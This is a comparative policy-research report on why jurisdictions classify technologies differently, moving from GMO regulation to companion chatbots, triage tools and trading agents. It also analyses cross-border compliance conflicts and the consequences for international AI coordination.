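Jasanoff had acknowledged a related criticism in *Technological Risk and Cultures of Rationality*, that many scholars regard political culture as whatever remains after other explanations have failed. She replied that those other explanations are ad hoc, since scholars use economics to explain one country's policy and history to explain another's. She also pointed out that countries keep similar styles of decision-making across many unrelated issues.

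### Vogel on changing risk politics

The United States and Europe seem to have swapped places as the stricter regulator, a sudden reversal that a slowly changing culture should not produce. Lynch and Vogel (2001), in *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States*, note that from the 1960s to the mid-1980s the United States usually regulated health and environmental risks more strictly. The FDA often approved new drugs years after European regulators did. In 1989 the United States became the only country to ban Alar, a chemical sprayed on apples, despite little evidence that it posed more than a minimal cancer risk. The EU has since become stricter on many other risks, including growth hormones in beef and hazardous chemicals in electronics.

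AICGS (2013), a research institute on German-American relations, uses this "flip-flop" to reject the common view that Americans are simply more willing to take risks. The flip-flop is weaker evidence against Jasanoff's theory, which concerns how governments make decisions rather than how much risk people will take. She argues that US officials used scientific advice to settle the question of modified crops before it became a public controversy.

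Lynch and Vogel also doubt that Europe was protecting its farmers. European farmers grew very little soya and needed imports for animal feed, so restrictions on American crops tended to raise their costs. European companies that had developed modified crops, such as Novartis and Zeneca, lost sales too. But economic interest may still have mattered, because Europe's biotechnology industry was smaller and the restrictions may have had fewer powerful opponents there. Just Food, reporting on a related paper by Lynch and Vogel, cites estimates of about 1,300 biotechnology companies in the United States with 153,000 employees, against 485 in the EU with 39,000.

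*The Politics of Precaution* (Vogel, 2012) gives three related causes for the reversal. Europeans became more alarmed about risks while Americans grew more satisfied with existing rules. Regulation became a partisan issue in the United States but not in the EU. American officials began to require stronger evidence of risk before acting, while the EU adopted the precautionary principle, which lets officials restrict a technology whose dangers are still uncertain.

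A food scandal contributed to European alarm about genetically modified food. The British government had long assured people that "mad cow" disease posed no danger to humans. In 1996 it announced that ten people had developed a fatal brain disease, probably from exposure to infected cattle. The first modified soya from the United States arrived later that year. Between 1996 and 1998, strong opposition to modified food in Britain rose from 29 to 40 per cent.

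The two sides chose their categories in 1986 and 1990, before the scandal broke. Public anger can explain why Europe almost stopped approving modified crops in the late 1990s, but not why European law had already put them in a category of their own. Lynch and Vogel also include a new European "civic culture" among their causes, so their disagreement with Jasanoff is partly about how fast a culture can change.

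### Agencies that compete for a technology or avoid it

A struggle between officials may better explain the choice between regulating products and regulating processes. Lynch and Vogel describe two camps in the US government. The White House science office and the Department of Agriculture wanted to promote biotechnology and regulate only its products, while the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted new procedures for assessing modified organisms. In 1984 the White House took control of the question by setting up a working group under a cabinet council, with meetings closed to the public.

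The European Commission was split in much the same way, but the other camp won. Its environment department took the lead and drafted a directive that regulated the process. The science department objected strongly but could not change the draft after it went to the Council of Ministers. If the EPA had led in Washington, or the science department in Brussels, the two laws might have been much more similar.

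In their general theory of such struggles, the US political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones use "venue" to mean an institution with the power to decide an issue, such as an agency, a court, a legislative committee or a state government. Their 1991 study of nuclear power examines how one way of describing an issue can succeed in some venues and fail in others, which gives the losing side a reason to try elsewhere. Officials responsible for energy supply, for example, may be less receptive to arguments about radiation than a court hearing a claim from people who live near a reactor.

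Institutions also compete for control of an issue, and a decision in one place can spread. Baumgartner and Jones's *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics* gives the example of tobacco. Mississippi's attorney general developed new legal arguments against the cigarette companies, other states copied the arguments, and the resulting settlement cost the industry hundreds of billions of dollars. Critics of chatbots have similarly turned to state legislatures, attorneys general and courts while Congress debates its own bills.

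Campaigners do not always weigh their options carefully before choosing a venue. *Venue Shopping, Political Strategy, and Policy Change*, a study of Canadian forest campaigns, found that the choice can be experimental or reflect an organisation's identity. A bereaved family may sue a chatbot company because a lawyer offers to take the case, without having compared courts with regulators.

Some agencies would rather not regulate a new technology. *Controlling Controversial Science* (McManigal, 2013) describes how the White House had to push a reluctant Department of Agriculture to take responsibility for regulating the planting of modified crops. It cites the political scientist Moshe Maor, who found that regulators claim jurisdiction over a new technology when their reputation is at stake, either because of evidence that the technology could do harm or because a rival agency is about to step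 in.

Jasanoff had noticed that the United States was more permissive than Britain on crops but less permissive on stem cells. McManigal studied this reversal using archives and more than 40 interviews. He argues that each country was permissive where it had set up a trusted decision-making system early, which was the Coordinated Framework for crops in the United States and a 1990 law on embryo research in Britain. Comparing two technologies in the same two countries was a good design, because a general national attitude to risk cannot easily explain opposite results. But a well-organised system is evidently not enough, since the EU later improved its own system for approving crops and stayed restrictive. McManigal attributes this to member states' continued political control over approvals.

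### Inherited statutes and agency remits in the AI cases

Triage tools provide the clearest evidence that older laws still affect classification. The two versions of Infermedica's tool are in different EU device classes mainly because one entered the market under an earlier law. Great Britain left the EU's legal system before the newer regulation took effect in 2021 and kept rules derived from the earlier law, which helps explain its lighter classes even if British attitudes to medical software never changed.

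Statutes also reflect the events that prompted them. The EU adopted its stricter device regulation after a scandal over French breast implants that contained industrial silicone. Legislators wanted closer checks on manufacturers, and years later a company with a symptom checker had to meet the new requirements.

In the United States, laws that predate companion chatbots regulate drugs and medical devices strictly and information technology lightly. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025) draws this contrast. Companion chatbots fell under the lighter rules although they can affect users' health, which helps explain why they had so few specific rules before 2025. New York and California then wrote new definitions instead of extending medical device law. The contrast does not explain that choice, but federal control of medical device law left the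 states little room to extend it.

Australia is the best example of an agency's remit shaping a category. Fraser and colleagues write that the scope of Australia's online safety code reflects the remit of the eSafety Commissioner, who has broad powers over harmful online content. The code largely does not cover emotional dependence, which closely fits the prediction. Italy's data protection case against Replika also fits.

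But Fraser and colleagues also point to strong support in Australian politics for protecting children online. Australia requires social media platforms to keep children under 16 from having accounts. A parliament that worries about what children see online is more likely to create a powerful content regulator, so the regulator's remit and the public mood are not separate causes. The three researchers did not observe eSafety's staff, who might describe their reasons differently.

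The SEC has not proposed a new category for trading agents, which may be an example of an agency avoiding one. If Maor is right, this should change when a trading agent causes a widely reported loss or when the CFTC tries to take the lead.

### Deaths and the spread of concern

The deaths of young users preceded the US laws on AI companions. Fraser and colleagues write that victims' parents and their legal representatives contributed to the New York and California laws of 2025. The protocols these laws require for suicidal thoughts also address what went wrong in those cases. This is good evidence that the deaths influenced both when the laws were passed and what they require.

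Deaths linked to chatbots are only weak evidence for why countries chose different legal categories. Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, teenagers who died by suicide after using chatbots, lived in Florida and California, but New York's companion chatbot law took effect first. Their deaths became known around the world, yet Australia still regulated content. In 2023, a Belgian father died by suicide after a chatbot on the app Chai reinforced his suicidal thoughts. EU legislators were still negotiating the AI Act, but they did not add a category for companion chatbots. However, he was an adult, and lawmakers often respond more strongly to harm to children.

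China acted without a comparably publicised death at home. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) reports that Chinese policy discussions frequently cite the Character.AI case. In September 2025 an influential Chinese standards body listed dependence on human-like AI among the risks in its AI safety framework, and the draft companion rules followed in December.

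China's early AI rules mainly extended the state's control of online content to AI. A 2023 regulation on generative AI mentioned addiction only vaguely, and officials did not follow up on it. The later rules on AI companions added protections against psychological harms while keeping the content controls.

China could also draw on existing policies that limited how long children could play video games, banned phones during school and required mobile internet providers to offer a mode for minors. Singer and Sheehan describe the draft as the first use of these anti-addiction methods on AI. A death abroad may therefore have made the risk seem urgent to China, which then responded with methods it already used. A country without such policies might have responded to the same death differently, for example by requiring a warning label.

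### Political systems and free speech

Singer and Sheehan think the two countries' methods of enforcement reflect their political systems. California's 2025 law requires companies to publish information about their safety measures and lets injured users sue. China's rules prescribe more of the technical measures and rely on officials to enforce them. Chinese regulators also write broad rules and leave many definitions to technical standards. The legal scholar Hong Yanqing has proposed counting a conversation as emotional interaction if it meets two of three criteria: the system recognises the user's emotions, it adjusts its replies to those emotions, and the replies follow a structured empathetic style.

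California's reliance on lawsuits matches Jasanoff's description of the United States. New York's approach matches it less well, because only the attorney general can enforce its companion laws, and its 2026 law bans certain features in advance. National culture cannot explain a difference between two American states, but it may explain why both legislatures wrote their definitions into statute instead of leaving them to a standards committee.

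Constitutional law could have a similar influence. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to children because games are protected speech. American lawmakers therefore have a reason to regulate a chatbot's memory, reminders and age checks instead of the ideas it expresses. Australia's constitution protects only political communication, so the eSafety Commissioner is freer to restrict content.

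The First Amendment probably does not explain why New York and California define companion chatbots by the relationship and Australia does not. China also defines them by the relationship, and its courts do not protect speech as American courts do. Nor have US lawmakers been very cautious about restricting speech, since New York's 2026 law limits what a chatbot may tell a minor about its feelings. The First Amendment may have more effect later, if companies challenge these laws and judges strike some of them down.

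Biotechnology has a clearer example of constitutional law determining a classification. Jasanoff notes that Germany's Constitutional Court gave the embryo full human dignity from fertilisation, which left legislators little room to permit research that destroys embryos. Even here, the court's reading was arguably part of German political culture after the Nazi era.

### Economic interest and lobbying

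California was among the first places to regulate companion chatbots, even though OpenAI and Character.AI are based there, which suggests that governments don't simply protect profitable industries. Governor Newsom's veto of the stricter AB 1064 is consistent with the idea that economic interest limits how far a government regulates without preventing it from regulating at all.

China provides a better test because a prediction came before the result. In February 2026, Singer and Sheehan doubted that Chinese officials would apply the draft companion rules to all chatbots, partly because this would hurt the country's competitiveness in AI. The draft's requirements included getting each user's separate consent before training models on their conversations, while existing Chinese standards allowed such training unless the user opted out. The final rules in April had a narrower scope, as Singer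 and Sheehan expected. Officials may have wanted to protect Chinese companies, but they may also have been clarifying a vague draft.

Lobbying records sometimes show companies arguing about a legal category. In June 2023 TIME published a paper that OpenAI had sent to EU officials in 2022. OpenAI objected to a proposal that could have made systems such as ChatGPT high-risk under the AI Act if their output might pass for human work. It argued that its language model GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself. The final Act does not treat general-purpose systems as automatically high-risk. OpenAI wanted this outcome, but so did other companies, and legislators had their own reasons to hesitate over a category that could cover almost any chatbot.

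Companies have had mixed success elsewhere. New York's 2026 law still covers many of the homework and coding tools that the Business Council of New York State wanted left out. The CFTC dropped the registration category that trading firms opposed in Regulation AT, but the agency's leadership had changed since the original proposal, so the firms' objections may not have been decisive. A consultation response shows what a company asked for, but a researcher would need successive drafts, meeting records or interviews with officials to learn whether the response changed anyone's mind.

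### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

There are about as many explanations as jurisdictions with detailed rules on companion chatbots, and those jurisdictions did not decide independently. Singer and Sheehan note that Chinese policy experts follow US regulation closely and often adapt parts of it. Two countries may adopt similar rules because they have similar institutions or because one borrowed from the other's law.

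In *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) compare the AI policies of seven countries and the EU, chosen for their differences in technical capacity and form of government. They warn that these eight are not a representative sample. Comparing them can therefore suggest possible causes but can't show how often each one operates, and adding a few more large countries would not change that.

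Comparing several AI products within the same countries, as McManigal did with crops and stem cells, would help. The existing cases already suggest that Europe is not consistently more cautious than the United States. The EU is stricter on triage tools for patients, but New York and California have more specific rules on companion chatbots, and the EU has left trading agents off the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. Differences between agencies and statutes fit this mixed pattern better than a general European fear of technology does.

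The US states with chatbot laws offer another useful comparison because they share the federal constitution and federal device law. Researchers could check whether the states' definitions vary with who drafted the bill, which companies lobbied and whether a local family campaigned for it. If the definitions vary mainly with the drafter, that would be evidence that agencies and venues are important. None of these local explanations would matter much if neighbouring states copied each other's text.

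Comparing Australia with New Zealand could help separate the effect of an agency's remit from that of political culture. The two countries have similar legal traditions, but New Zealand had no online safety regulator with comparable powers when Australia adopted its code. The eSafety Commissioner's remit would look less important if New Zealand also regulated companion chatbots mainly by their content, and more important if it chose consumer or health law, provided that its officials had not set out to avoid the Australian model.

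## Can one product meet all the categories at once?

A company could offer one companion app in China, New York, California, Australia and the EU and meet nearly every duty by following the strictest rule on each point. True conflicts are rare and mostly concern what the company must keep, delete or disclose.

Suppose the maker of the emotional support chatbot launches one text-only version in all five places and makes no medical claims for it. The table shows the maker's main duties from July 2027, when the last of California's main rules for children takes effect.

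| Duty | China | New York | California | Australia | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age checks | Identify minors; get a parent's consent under 14 | Check age before offering "unsafe" features | Determine age, or protect everyone as a child | Required if the risk of harmful content is high | No express duty in the AI Act, but the GDPR can require checks |
| Suicidal talk | Intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact | Refer to crisis services | Refer; if a child is in imminent danger, alert a linked parent or connect a helpline | Limit content that encourages self-harm | No specific duty; strict rules on health data |
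| Reminders | Say it is an AI; note the time every two hours | At the start and every three hours | If a user could be misled; periodically for children | No specific duty | At the first interaction, unless obvious |
| Records | Keep network logs; let users delete chats | Delete age-check data at once | Keep some children's self-harm chats for three years | Destroy or de-identify data no longer needed | Erase on request, with exceptions |
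| Before launch | Safety report to the provincial regulator | No filing | Internal risk assessment | Internal risk assessment | Internal data protection assessment if the risk is high |

### Reminders and age checks

The reminder duties are similar enough for one message to cover most of them. China's measures require a reminder about time spent after every two hours of continuous use, according to the full text in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa. Latham & Watkins ties this reminder to signs of dependence, but in the translation it applies to every user. New York requires a reminder every three hours that the user is not talking to a human. A notice every two hours that gives both facts would satisfy both laws.

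The repeated AI notice would come too late for children in California, whose sessions end after an hour by default. SB 1119 requires the operator to repeat the notice "periodically" during long conversations with a child but sets no interval. The maker could show children the notice more often.

Age checks differ more, though one system could still satisfy every law. New York's 2026 law does not let a company accept a user's own claim to be an adult. According to the text from the New York State Senate, the company must also offer more than one way to check age, including one that either needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the company.

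California lets the company use an age bracket sent by the user's device or app store. The bracket usually comes from a birth date someone typed in when setting up the device, so New York might treat it as the user's own claim. The company would be safer using New York's stronger check everywhere and adding parental consent for Chinese users under 14, but then an adult in Lyon would have to prove their age because of a New York law.

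### Contacting a relative about a suicidal user

All five places allow the chatbot to respond to a suicidal user with sympathy and a crisis line number. China also requires the provider to promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact if the user clearly shows an intention to attempt suicide. The provider must ask for that person's details at registration.

In the EU, a message such as "I don't want to be alive" is health data, which the GDPR bars companies from processing unless an exception applies. The most practical exception is explicit consent. The maker could ask new users to name a contact and agree to let it alert that person in an emergency. If the user agrees, the maker can follow both laws.

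The difficult case is an adult who refuses consent or later withdraws it. The GDPR has an exception for saving a life, but only when the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. That might cover a young child or someone who has stopped replying after an overdose, but probably not an adult who is still typing "don't tell my sister". The Chinese duty does not provide a legal basis either, because the GDPR recognises only legal obligations under EU or member state law.

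The duties conflict only if both laws cover the same user. They normally don't, because China's measures cover services offered to the public in China, while the GDPR mainly protects people in the EU. But the GDPR also applies to companies established in the EU, wherever their users are, so a Berlin company with a user in Shanghai could have to obey both laws.

Lawyers disagree about whether China's measures apply to a company that serves Chinese users from Berlin. Latham & Watkins thinks it's unlikely that they do. *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* (贾 and 龙, 2026), a commentary by the Chinese law firm Han Kun on the draft measures, says the wording could include services supplied from abroad. The final text still refers to the public within China and does not mention foreign providers. If Latham & Watkins is right, the conflict mostly disappears unless the Berlin company also sets up a service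 inside China.

The Chinese duty is also somewhat flexible, because the measures require providers to identify users in danger while protecting their privacy and personal information. The company could refuse to serve anyone who will not agree to emergency contact, but European regulators may not consider consent freely given if users cannot get the service without it.

Facebook faced a similar problem in 2017, when it introduced software to detect posts by suicidal users and send those posts to human reviewers. It left the EU out because of privacy law. In 2020 it brought a limited version to Europe that could hide or remove posts but did not send them to the reviewers who could alert emergency services.

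### Detecting distress in text and in a voice

The EU AI Act's special rules for emotion recognition do not cover a chatbot that only reads what a user types. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, such as facial expressions or voice. The meaning of a typed sentence is not biometric data. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on banned AI practices therefore exclude systems that infer emotion from the content of a text, but include those that infer it from how a person types.

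A voice version would probably stay outside these rules if it transcribed speech and analysed only the words. If it also analysed the voice for trembling, it would be an emotion recognition system, which would put it on the Act's high-risk list, and users would have to be told about it. The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons.

None of this contradicts China's duty to respond to distress. The maker could offer the voice version in both places if it met the high-risk requirements, or it could rely on words alone.

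### Keeping and deleting records

China's Cybersecurity Law requires providers to keep network logs for at least six months. New York requires companies to immediately delete information collected for an age check, unless New York or federal law requires them to keep it. That exception does not cover Chinese or Californian retention rules.

The maker can avoid most of this problem by limiting what it logs. A log can record that a check took place at 9:04 without storing the selfie or identity document. New York's text is unclear on whether the company may keep the result, but rechecking every adult's age in each session would be impractical.

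A maker could obey both California's and New York's rules on health information by keeping the conversation in an archive that the chatbot cannot read. California requires the maker to preserve records of self-harm, while New York's statute restricts a companion's *use* of health information from an earlier session and does not mention storage. In *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, LaCasse quotes Governor Hochul as saying at the signing that "no longer will chatbots be allowed to keep sensitive information" about a minor's health. The statute contains no such ban, which would contradict California's duty to preserve records.

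Following the stricter rule could make the chatbot less safe. California lets a chatbot carry over information it needs to protect a child, but New York's restriction has no such exception. If a girl mentions suicide on Monday and asks about the strength of a medicine on Wednesday, a chatbot following New York's rule may have to treat the second question as unrelated. A company could argue that the restriction doesn't cover a separate safety monitor because the monitor is not a feature of the companion, and the attorney general could confirm this in a rule.

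California and the EU come closest to contradicting each other. Under the text of California's SB 1119 on GovBuddy, an operator must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years and may not delete the child's account during that time. Both requirements apply if the operator has alerted a parent to an imminent danger, or knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations.

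Suppose this happens to a 16-year-old in San Diego. Her family then moves to Munich, and she asks the company to erase everything. The California statute does not say that the duty ends when a child leaves the state. The GDPR allows a company to refuse erasure if EU or member state law requires it to keep the data, but a California statute does not qualify. It also allows a company to refuse if it needs the data for legal claims, and the company would probably rely on this exception, since the conversation could be important evidence in a lawsuit. If a German regulator rejected that argument, the company could not obey both laws.

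### Assessments before launch

New York's 2025 law has no reporting requirement, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*, and the state's 2026 law does not require a filing before launch. China requires a safety assessment at launch, and another if new technology significantly changes the service or the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. China also requires providers to file details of their algorithms.

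California requires chatbot operators to assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially modified chatbot, and they may reuse an assessment made for another law if its scope and effect are substantially similar. The Chinese assessment also covers children's safety and responses to users in crisis, so much of the testing could serve both. But each government asks for some information the other does not, such as information about training data in China and an explanation of the benchmarks used in California. A major model update could require new paperwork in both places, and a company that wanted to release it everywhere on the same day would have to wait for whichever process took longer.

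The following table sorts the main pairs of duties into the three degrees of incompatibility.

| Pair of duties | Degree |
|---|---|
| Reminders in China and New York | Similar duties |
| Crisis referrals in New York and California | Similar duties |
| Age checks in New York and California | Different, but one product can meet both |
| Age checks in China and Australia | Different, but one product can meet both |
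| Logs in China and age data in New York | Different, but one product can meet both if its logs omit the evidence of age |
| Assessments in China and California | Different, but one product can meet both |
| Emergency contact in China and health data in the EU | Conflict if both laws cover an adult who refuses consent |
| Self-harm records in California and erasure in the EU | Possible conflict if the child moves |

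### Separate national versions

Most of these laws apply based on the user's location, so a company can comply by running different versions in different places. The New York version can omit memory of earlier conversations, and the Chinese version can collect emergency contacts. Geopolitechs noted that China's draft did not cover products aimed at users overseas. The Chinese company MiniMax already offers the companion app Xingye in China and a separate one, Talkie, abroad.

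Separate versions are less useful when a law applies because of where the company is established, as the GDPR does to the firm in Berlin. Moving some servers to Shanghai would not necessarily help if staff in Berlin still decided how to use the data.

Users also travel, and New York's 2026 law applies to anyone physically in the state, wherever they live. A parent in Los Angeles can switch on the chatbot's memory for a 15-year-old, but New York's law has no parental override. If the family spends a weekend in Manhattan, the chatbot is not allowed to use what the child told it about school on Thursday while they are there. The maker therefore has to choose the version based on where the user is now, rather than where they opened the account. An IP address gives only a rough location, and a VPN can disguise it.

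Different versions of a chatbot often share one language model, since training a second is expensive. Instructions and filters can change how the model behaves in each place, but some duties apply to the model itself. China requires training data to comply with "socialist core values". A company could legally sell a model trained on such data in Australia, but users there might get evasive answers about Chinese politics. New York's 2026 law lets courts order the destruction of algorithms, which could include a shared model. If a company had trained that model on teenagers' age-check selfies, users everywhere could lose the chatbot.

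A company loses most of its control when it releases a model's weights openly. Anyone can then download these parameters and run a companion at home, where the developer cannot detect the user's location, send a reminder or call a relative. New York and California place their duties on whoever provides the chatbot to a user, so if people run it themselves, there may be no operator. Australia's duties on sites that distribute models help somewhat, but they do not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

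### What compliance costs

Little direct evidence exists on what the companion laws cost. According to a legislative analysis of SB 1119, the number of affected operators in California was unknown, and one estimate put the number of companion apps in use worldwide at more than 100. Two groups seeking changes to the bill objected to it, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. The American Innovators Network argued that it would impose disproportionate costs on startups, and a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called its duties overly prescriptive. The final law exempts operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its independent audits until 2032, so complaints about earlier versions may overstate what small companies now have to pay.

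Better-known figures come from the debate over the EU's AI Act. A 2021 study for the European Commission's impact assessment estimated that setting up a quality management system would cost a company €193,000 to €330,000. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposed Act, used the study to argue that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had worked on the study objected that many companies already did some of the work and that the costs applied only to high-risk systems. A text-only companion is not normally high-risk, so neither figure is much use for estimating the support chatbot's costs.

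The evidence on how the GDPR affected apps is stronger because it comes from data on apps rather than companies' predictions. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by the economists Rebecca Janßen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. It concluded that the regulation led about a third of available apps to leave and halved the number of new ones entering. It did not put a value on the privacy that users gained.

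Google's chatbot Bard is an example of delay. Google opened it to users in the United States and the United Kingdom in March 2023 but launched it in the EU almost four months later, in July, after Ireland's data protection regulator had raised questions about privacy. The regulator said Google had improved transparency and user controls by then. A companion app's delay might be shorter or longer, depending on which regulator had questions.

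### Withholding the app or selling it without checks

If the maker keeps the support chatbot out of a country, people there lose whatever help it would have given them. Fraser and colleagues report that companion chatbots often complement human relationships and can support people through stress or loss. Without general chatbots, people can also lose help with schoolwork. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, warned that New York's bill would deprive minors of adaptive tutoring and push them towards unregulated foreign apps. The Business Council of New York State argued that poorer students would lose most. Both groups were lobbying against the bill, and their warnings are predictions rather than measured effects.

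Italy's temporary block on ChatGPT in 2023 provides some independent evidence. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian software developers' output on GitHub fell by about half for two working days, then recovered, and that the use of tools for evading the block increased. Some people will therefore keep using a blocked chatbot. A lonely 14-year-old may be less able to do so than a programmer, or may switch to a worse app.

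When a company sells a companion chatbot without checks, the users who rely on it most may be the most at risk. Fraser and colleagues calculate from OpenAI's figures that people have more than a million conversations about suicide with ChatGPT each week. Even if it handled 99.9 per cent of them well, more than a thousand a week would go badly. Coroners and doctors rarely record whether a person used chatbots, so deaths linked to unsafe apps may go uncounted.

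Taking features away from existing users can also hurt them. Fraser and colleagues describe reports of emotional loss after OpenAI and Replika made their chatbots less intimate, and recommend introducing restrictions gradually and with adequate notice. New York's 2026 law starts only about nine weeks after it was signed, and in that time companies have to build age checks and tell teenage users that their companion will stop remembering what they confide in it.

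## What does the divergence do to international coordination on AI?

Incompatible categories make it harder for governments to work together on AI, but seldom make it impossible. How a country classifies a system affects which officials attend international meetings about it, what they count as an incident, and whether other countries can use that country's approvals. The classification can also draw a government into a trade dispute. Regulators have cooperated most successfully on narrower matters, such as audits, evidence and terminology, where each country could keep its own categories.

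### Separate networks, records and approvals

A legal category determines which regulator is responsible, and each kind of regulator has its own international network. After Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, Europe's data protection authorities set up a joint task force on it. The task force's 2024 report covered issues within those authorities' remit, such as the legal basis for collecting training data and the accuracy of answers about people. The FDA meets its foreign counterparts at the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), while Ofcom and Australia's eSafety Commissioner belong to the Global Online Safety Regulators Network. All three groups have reason to discuss a chatbot that talks to suicidal teenagers, but they have different members and mostly meet separately. California's 2025 companion chatbot law has no main enforcement agency, so it is unclear who would represent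 it in any of these groups.

Regulators also record harm under different headings, even within one jurisdiction, so nobody could add their figures together and get a useful total. If a class IIb triage tool in the EU wrongly tells a patient to stay at home and the patient dies, the maker must report the death under medical device law. If the tool instead gave worse advice to one ethnic group, in breach of laws on fundamental rights, the maker would have to report that under the AI Act once the Act's high-risk duties apply. In the United States, the FDA does not enforce the duty to report injuries for a tool under enforcement discretion. California's SB 243 requires companion chatbot operators to report how often they refer users to crisis services, which measures what the chatbot did, not whether anyone was hurt.

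Approvals are also hard to exchange. Under mutual recognition, one jurisdiction accepts another's approval or test results as its own, so each needs approvals or results that the other can accept. If the emotional support chatbot has an EU certificate as a treatment for anxiety, but its US version is an ordinary wellness app, the EU has no US approval to accept.

Even matching legal categories may not be enough to secure mutual recognition. Switzerland rewrote its medical device law to match the EU's new regulation, but in May 2021 the EU let their recognition arrangement for devices lapse because the two sides had not agreed on a broader treaty. Swiss manufacturers then had to appoint representatives in the EU and relabel their products. Switzerland continued to accept EU certificates unilaterally.

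### US pressure over EU digital law

When the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, it brought another American product under the Digital Services Act, which US politicians were already attacking. Six weeks earlier, on 21 July 2026, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* that members of Congress wanted an investigation of that act and the Digital Markets Act under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. Section 301 lets the United States impose tariffs on a country whose trade practices it considers unfair, without waiting for an international ruling.

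President Trump announced a Section 301 investigation within days of the EU fining Google €890m for breaching the Digital Markets Act. Ingham (2026), in *Trump orders 301 investigation into EU over Google's €890m fine*, reports that he was also considering a tariff. CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* quotes him accusing the EU of "robbing" American companies and taxpayers. The United States had already imposed visa bans on Europeans involved in technology regulation, including the former EU commissioner Thierry Breton, according to Verfassungsblog.

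The dispute was over a competition law fine, not how the EU classifies AI. But ChatGPT's category brought it under one of the two laws the lawmakers had named. All three very large online search engines are American, which makes it easy to accuse the EU of discrimination. The EU can reply that the user threshold applies to every company, and that the equivalent tier for platforms includes Germany's Zalando and Chinese-owned TikTok.

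Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi, who argued for the designation in Verfassungsblog, cite an analysis in which the think tank Bruegel argues that lowering fines has no strategic benefit, because any fine could be a pretext for US retaliation and a smaller one would only reduce the EU's credibility. By the same reasoning, a less strict category for ChatGPT might not have protected the EU either. The three do see a weakness in the EU's position, because the Commission is a political body as well as the enforcer. It decides how to classify ChatGPT and also negotiates the EU's trade agreements. They suggest considering independent oversight to shield such decisions from political pressure.

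### The WTO case on modified crops

Governments can take complaints to the World Trade Organization (WTO) instead of imposing unilateral tariffs, and the WTO has already heard one major dispute involving a contested category. In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained about the EU's treatment of genetically modified crops, which European law regulated by how scientists made them.

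The WTO panel had to make its own classifications. It relied mainly on an agreement that covers measures against risks such as pests, diseases and food additives. The EU's rules came within that agreement partly because the panel held that a modified plant growing where nobody wants it can be a "pest", and that a gene added to a food crop can be an "additive".

In 2006 the panel ruled that the EU had caused undue delay by effectively suspending approvals between 1999 and 2003, and that six member states had banned particular crops without an adequate risk assessment. But it expressly did not decide whether modified crops were safe, whether they were "like" ordinary crops or whether the EU could require approval before sale, so the EU kept its separate category.

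The ruling required European officials to process applications without undue delay, but it could not create public support for the crops. Canada and Argentina later settled with the EU, which resumed approving modified crops, mostly for import. In 2015 the EU let member states ban cultivation for reasons other than safety, and more than half did so in at least part of their territory.

A complaint about ChatGPT's designation would run into similar limits. WTO rules on services depend partly on what each member promised for particular types of service, and the usual list of types dates from 1991, before web search engines were common, so a panel might first have to decide what kind of service a chatbot is. It could then find that the EU had treated American companies unfairly, but it would have little basis for deciding whether a conversation should count as a search. The losing government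 could also block the ruling by appealing, because the WTO's appeal body has been unable to hear new cases since December 2019.

### Do shared words lead to shared classifications?

Medical device regulators in the United States, China and the EU all sort products by risk and use many of the same terms. *Measuring Cross-Jurisdictional Transfer of Medical Device Risk Concepts with Explainable AI* (Han and Ceross, 2026) tested whether the risk concepts in EU law help predict how US and Chinese regulators classify devices. It used 141,942 records: 53,745 from the United States, 65,703 from China and 22,494 from the EU. The records cover medical devices in general, not AI software specifically.

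The three systems assign risk classes differently. The EU applies 22 written rules about a device's characteristics. The FDA relies heavily on whether a similar device is already on the market, and China matches each product to an entry in a catalogue. Han and Ceross took seven factors from the EU's rules: whether a device is implantable, surgically invasive, active (usually meaning powered), sterile or reusable, whether it has a measuring function, and whether people use it for more than 30 days.

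They then trained a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict each device's class. One version used only the text of the device's record, and another also used the seven factors. The researchers compared the two by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses members of a class or puts the wrong devices in it. If the factors mattered in a jurisdiction, adding them should have raised the score.

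The result depended on how the researchers identified the factors. Their symmetric method searched all three sets of records for keywords in the same way. Their tailored method used the information available in each jurisdiction's records, such as catalogue codes in China and the recorded classification rule in the EU.

| Jurisdiction | F1 from text alone | Gain from the factors, symmetric method | Gain from the factors, tailored method |
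|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 0.847 | 0.006 | 0.192 |
| China | 0.822 | 0.004 | 0.024 |
| United States | 0.894 | 0.003 | 0.006 |

All the symmetric gains are below 0.01. The large tailored gain for the EU is circular, because the researchers derived the factors partly from the rule that had determined the class. The only notable transfer between jurisdictions is therefore the gain of 0.024 for China. When the researchers controlled for device type, that gain shrank to between 0.004 and 0.016, depending on how the model represented text.

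The transfer also went in only one direction. Han and Ceross built similar sets of factors from the Chinese catalogue and from the FDA's product groups. The Chinese factors raised the score for EU devices by 0.004, and the FDA factors slightly lowered it.

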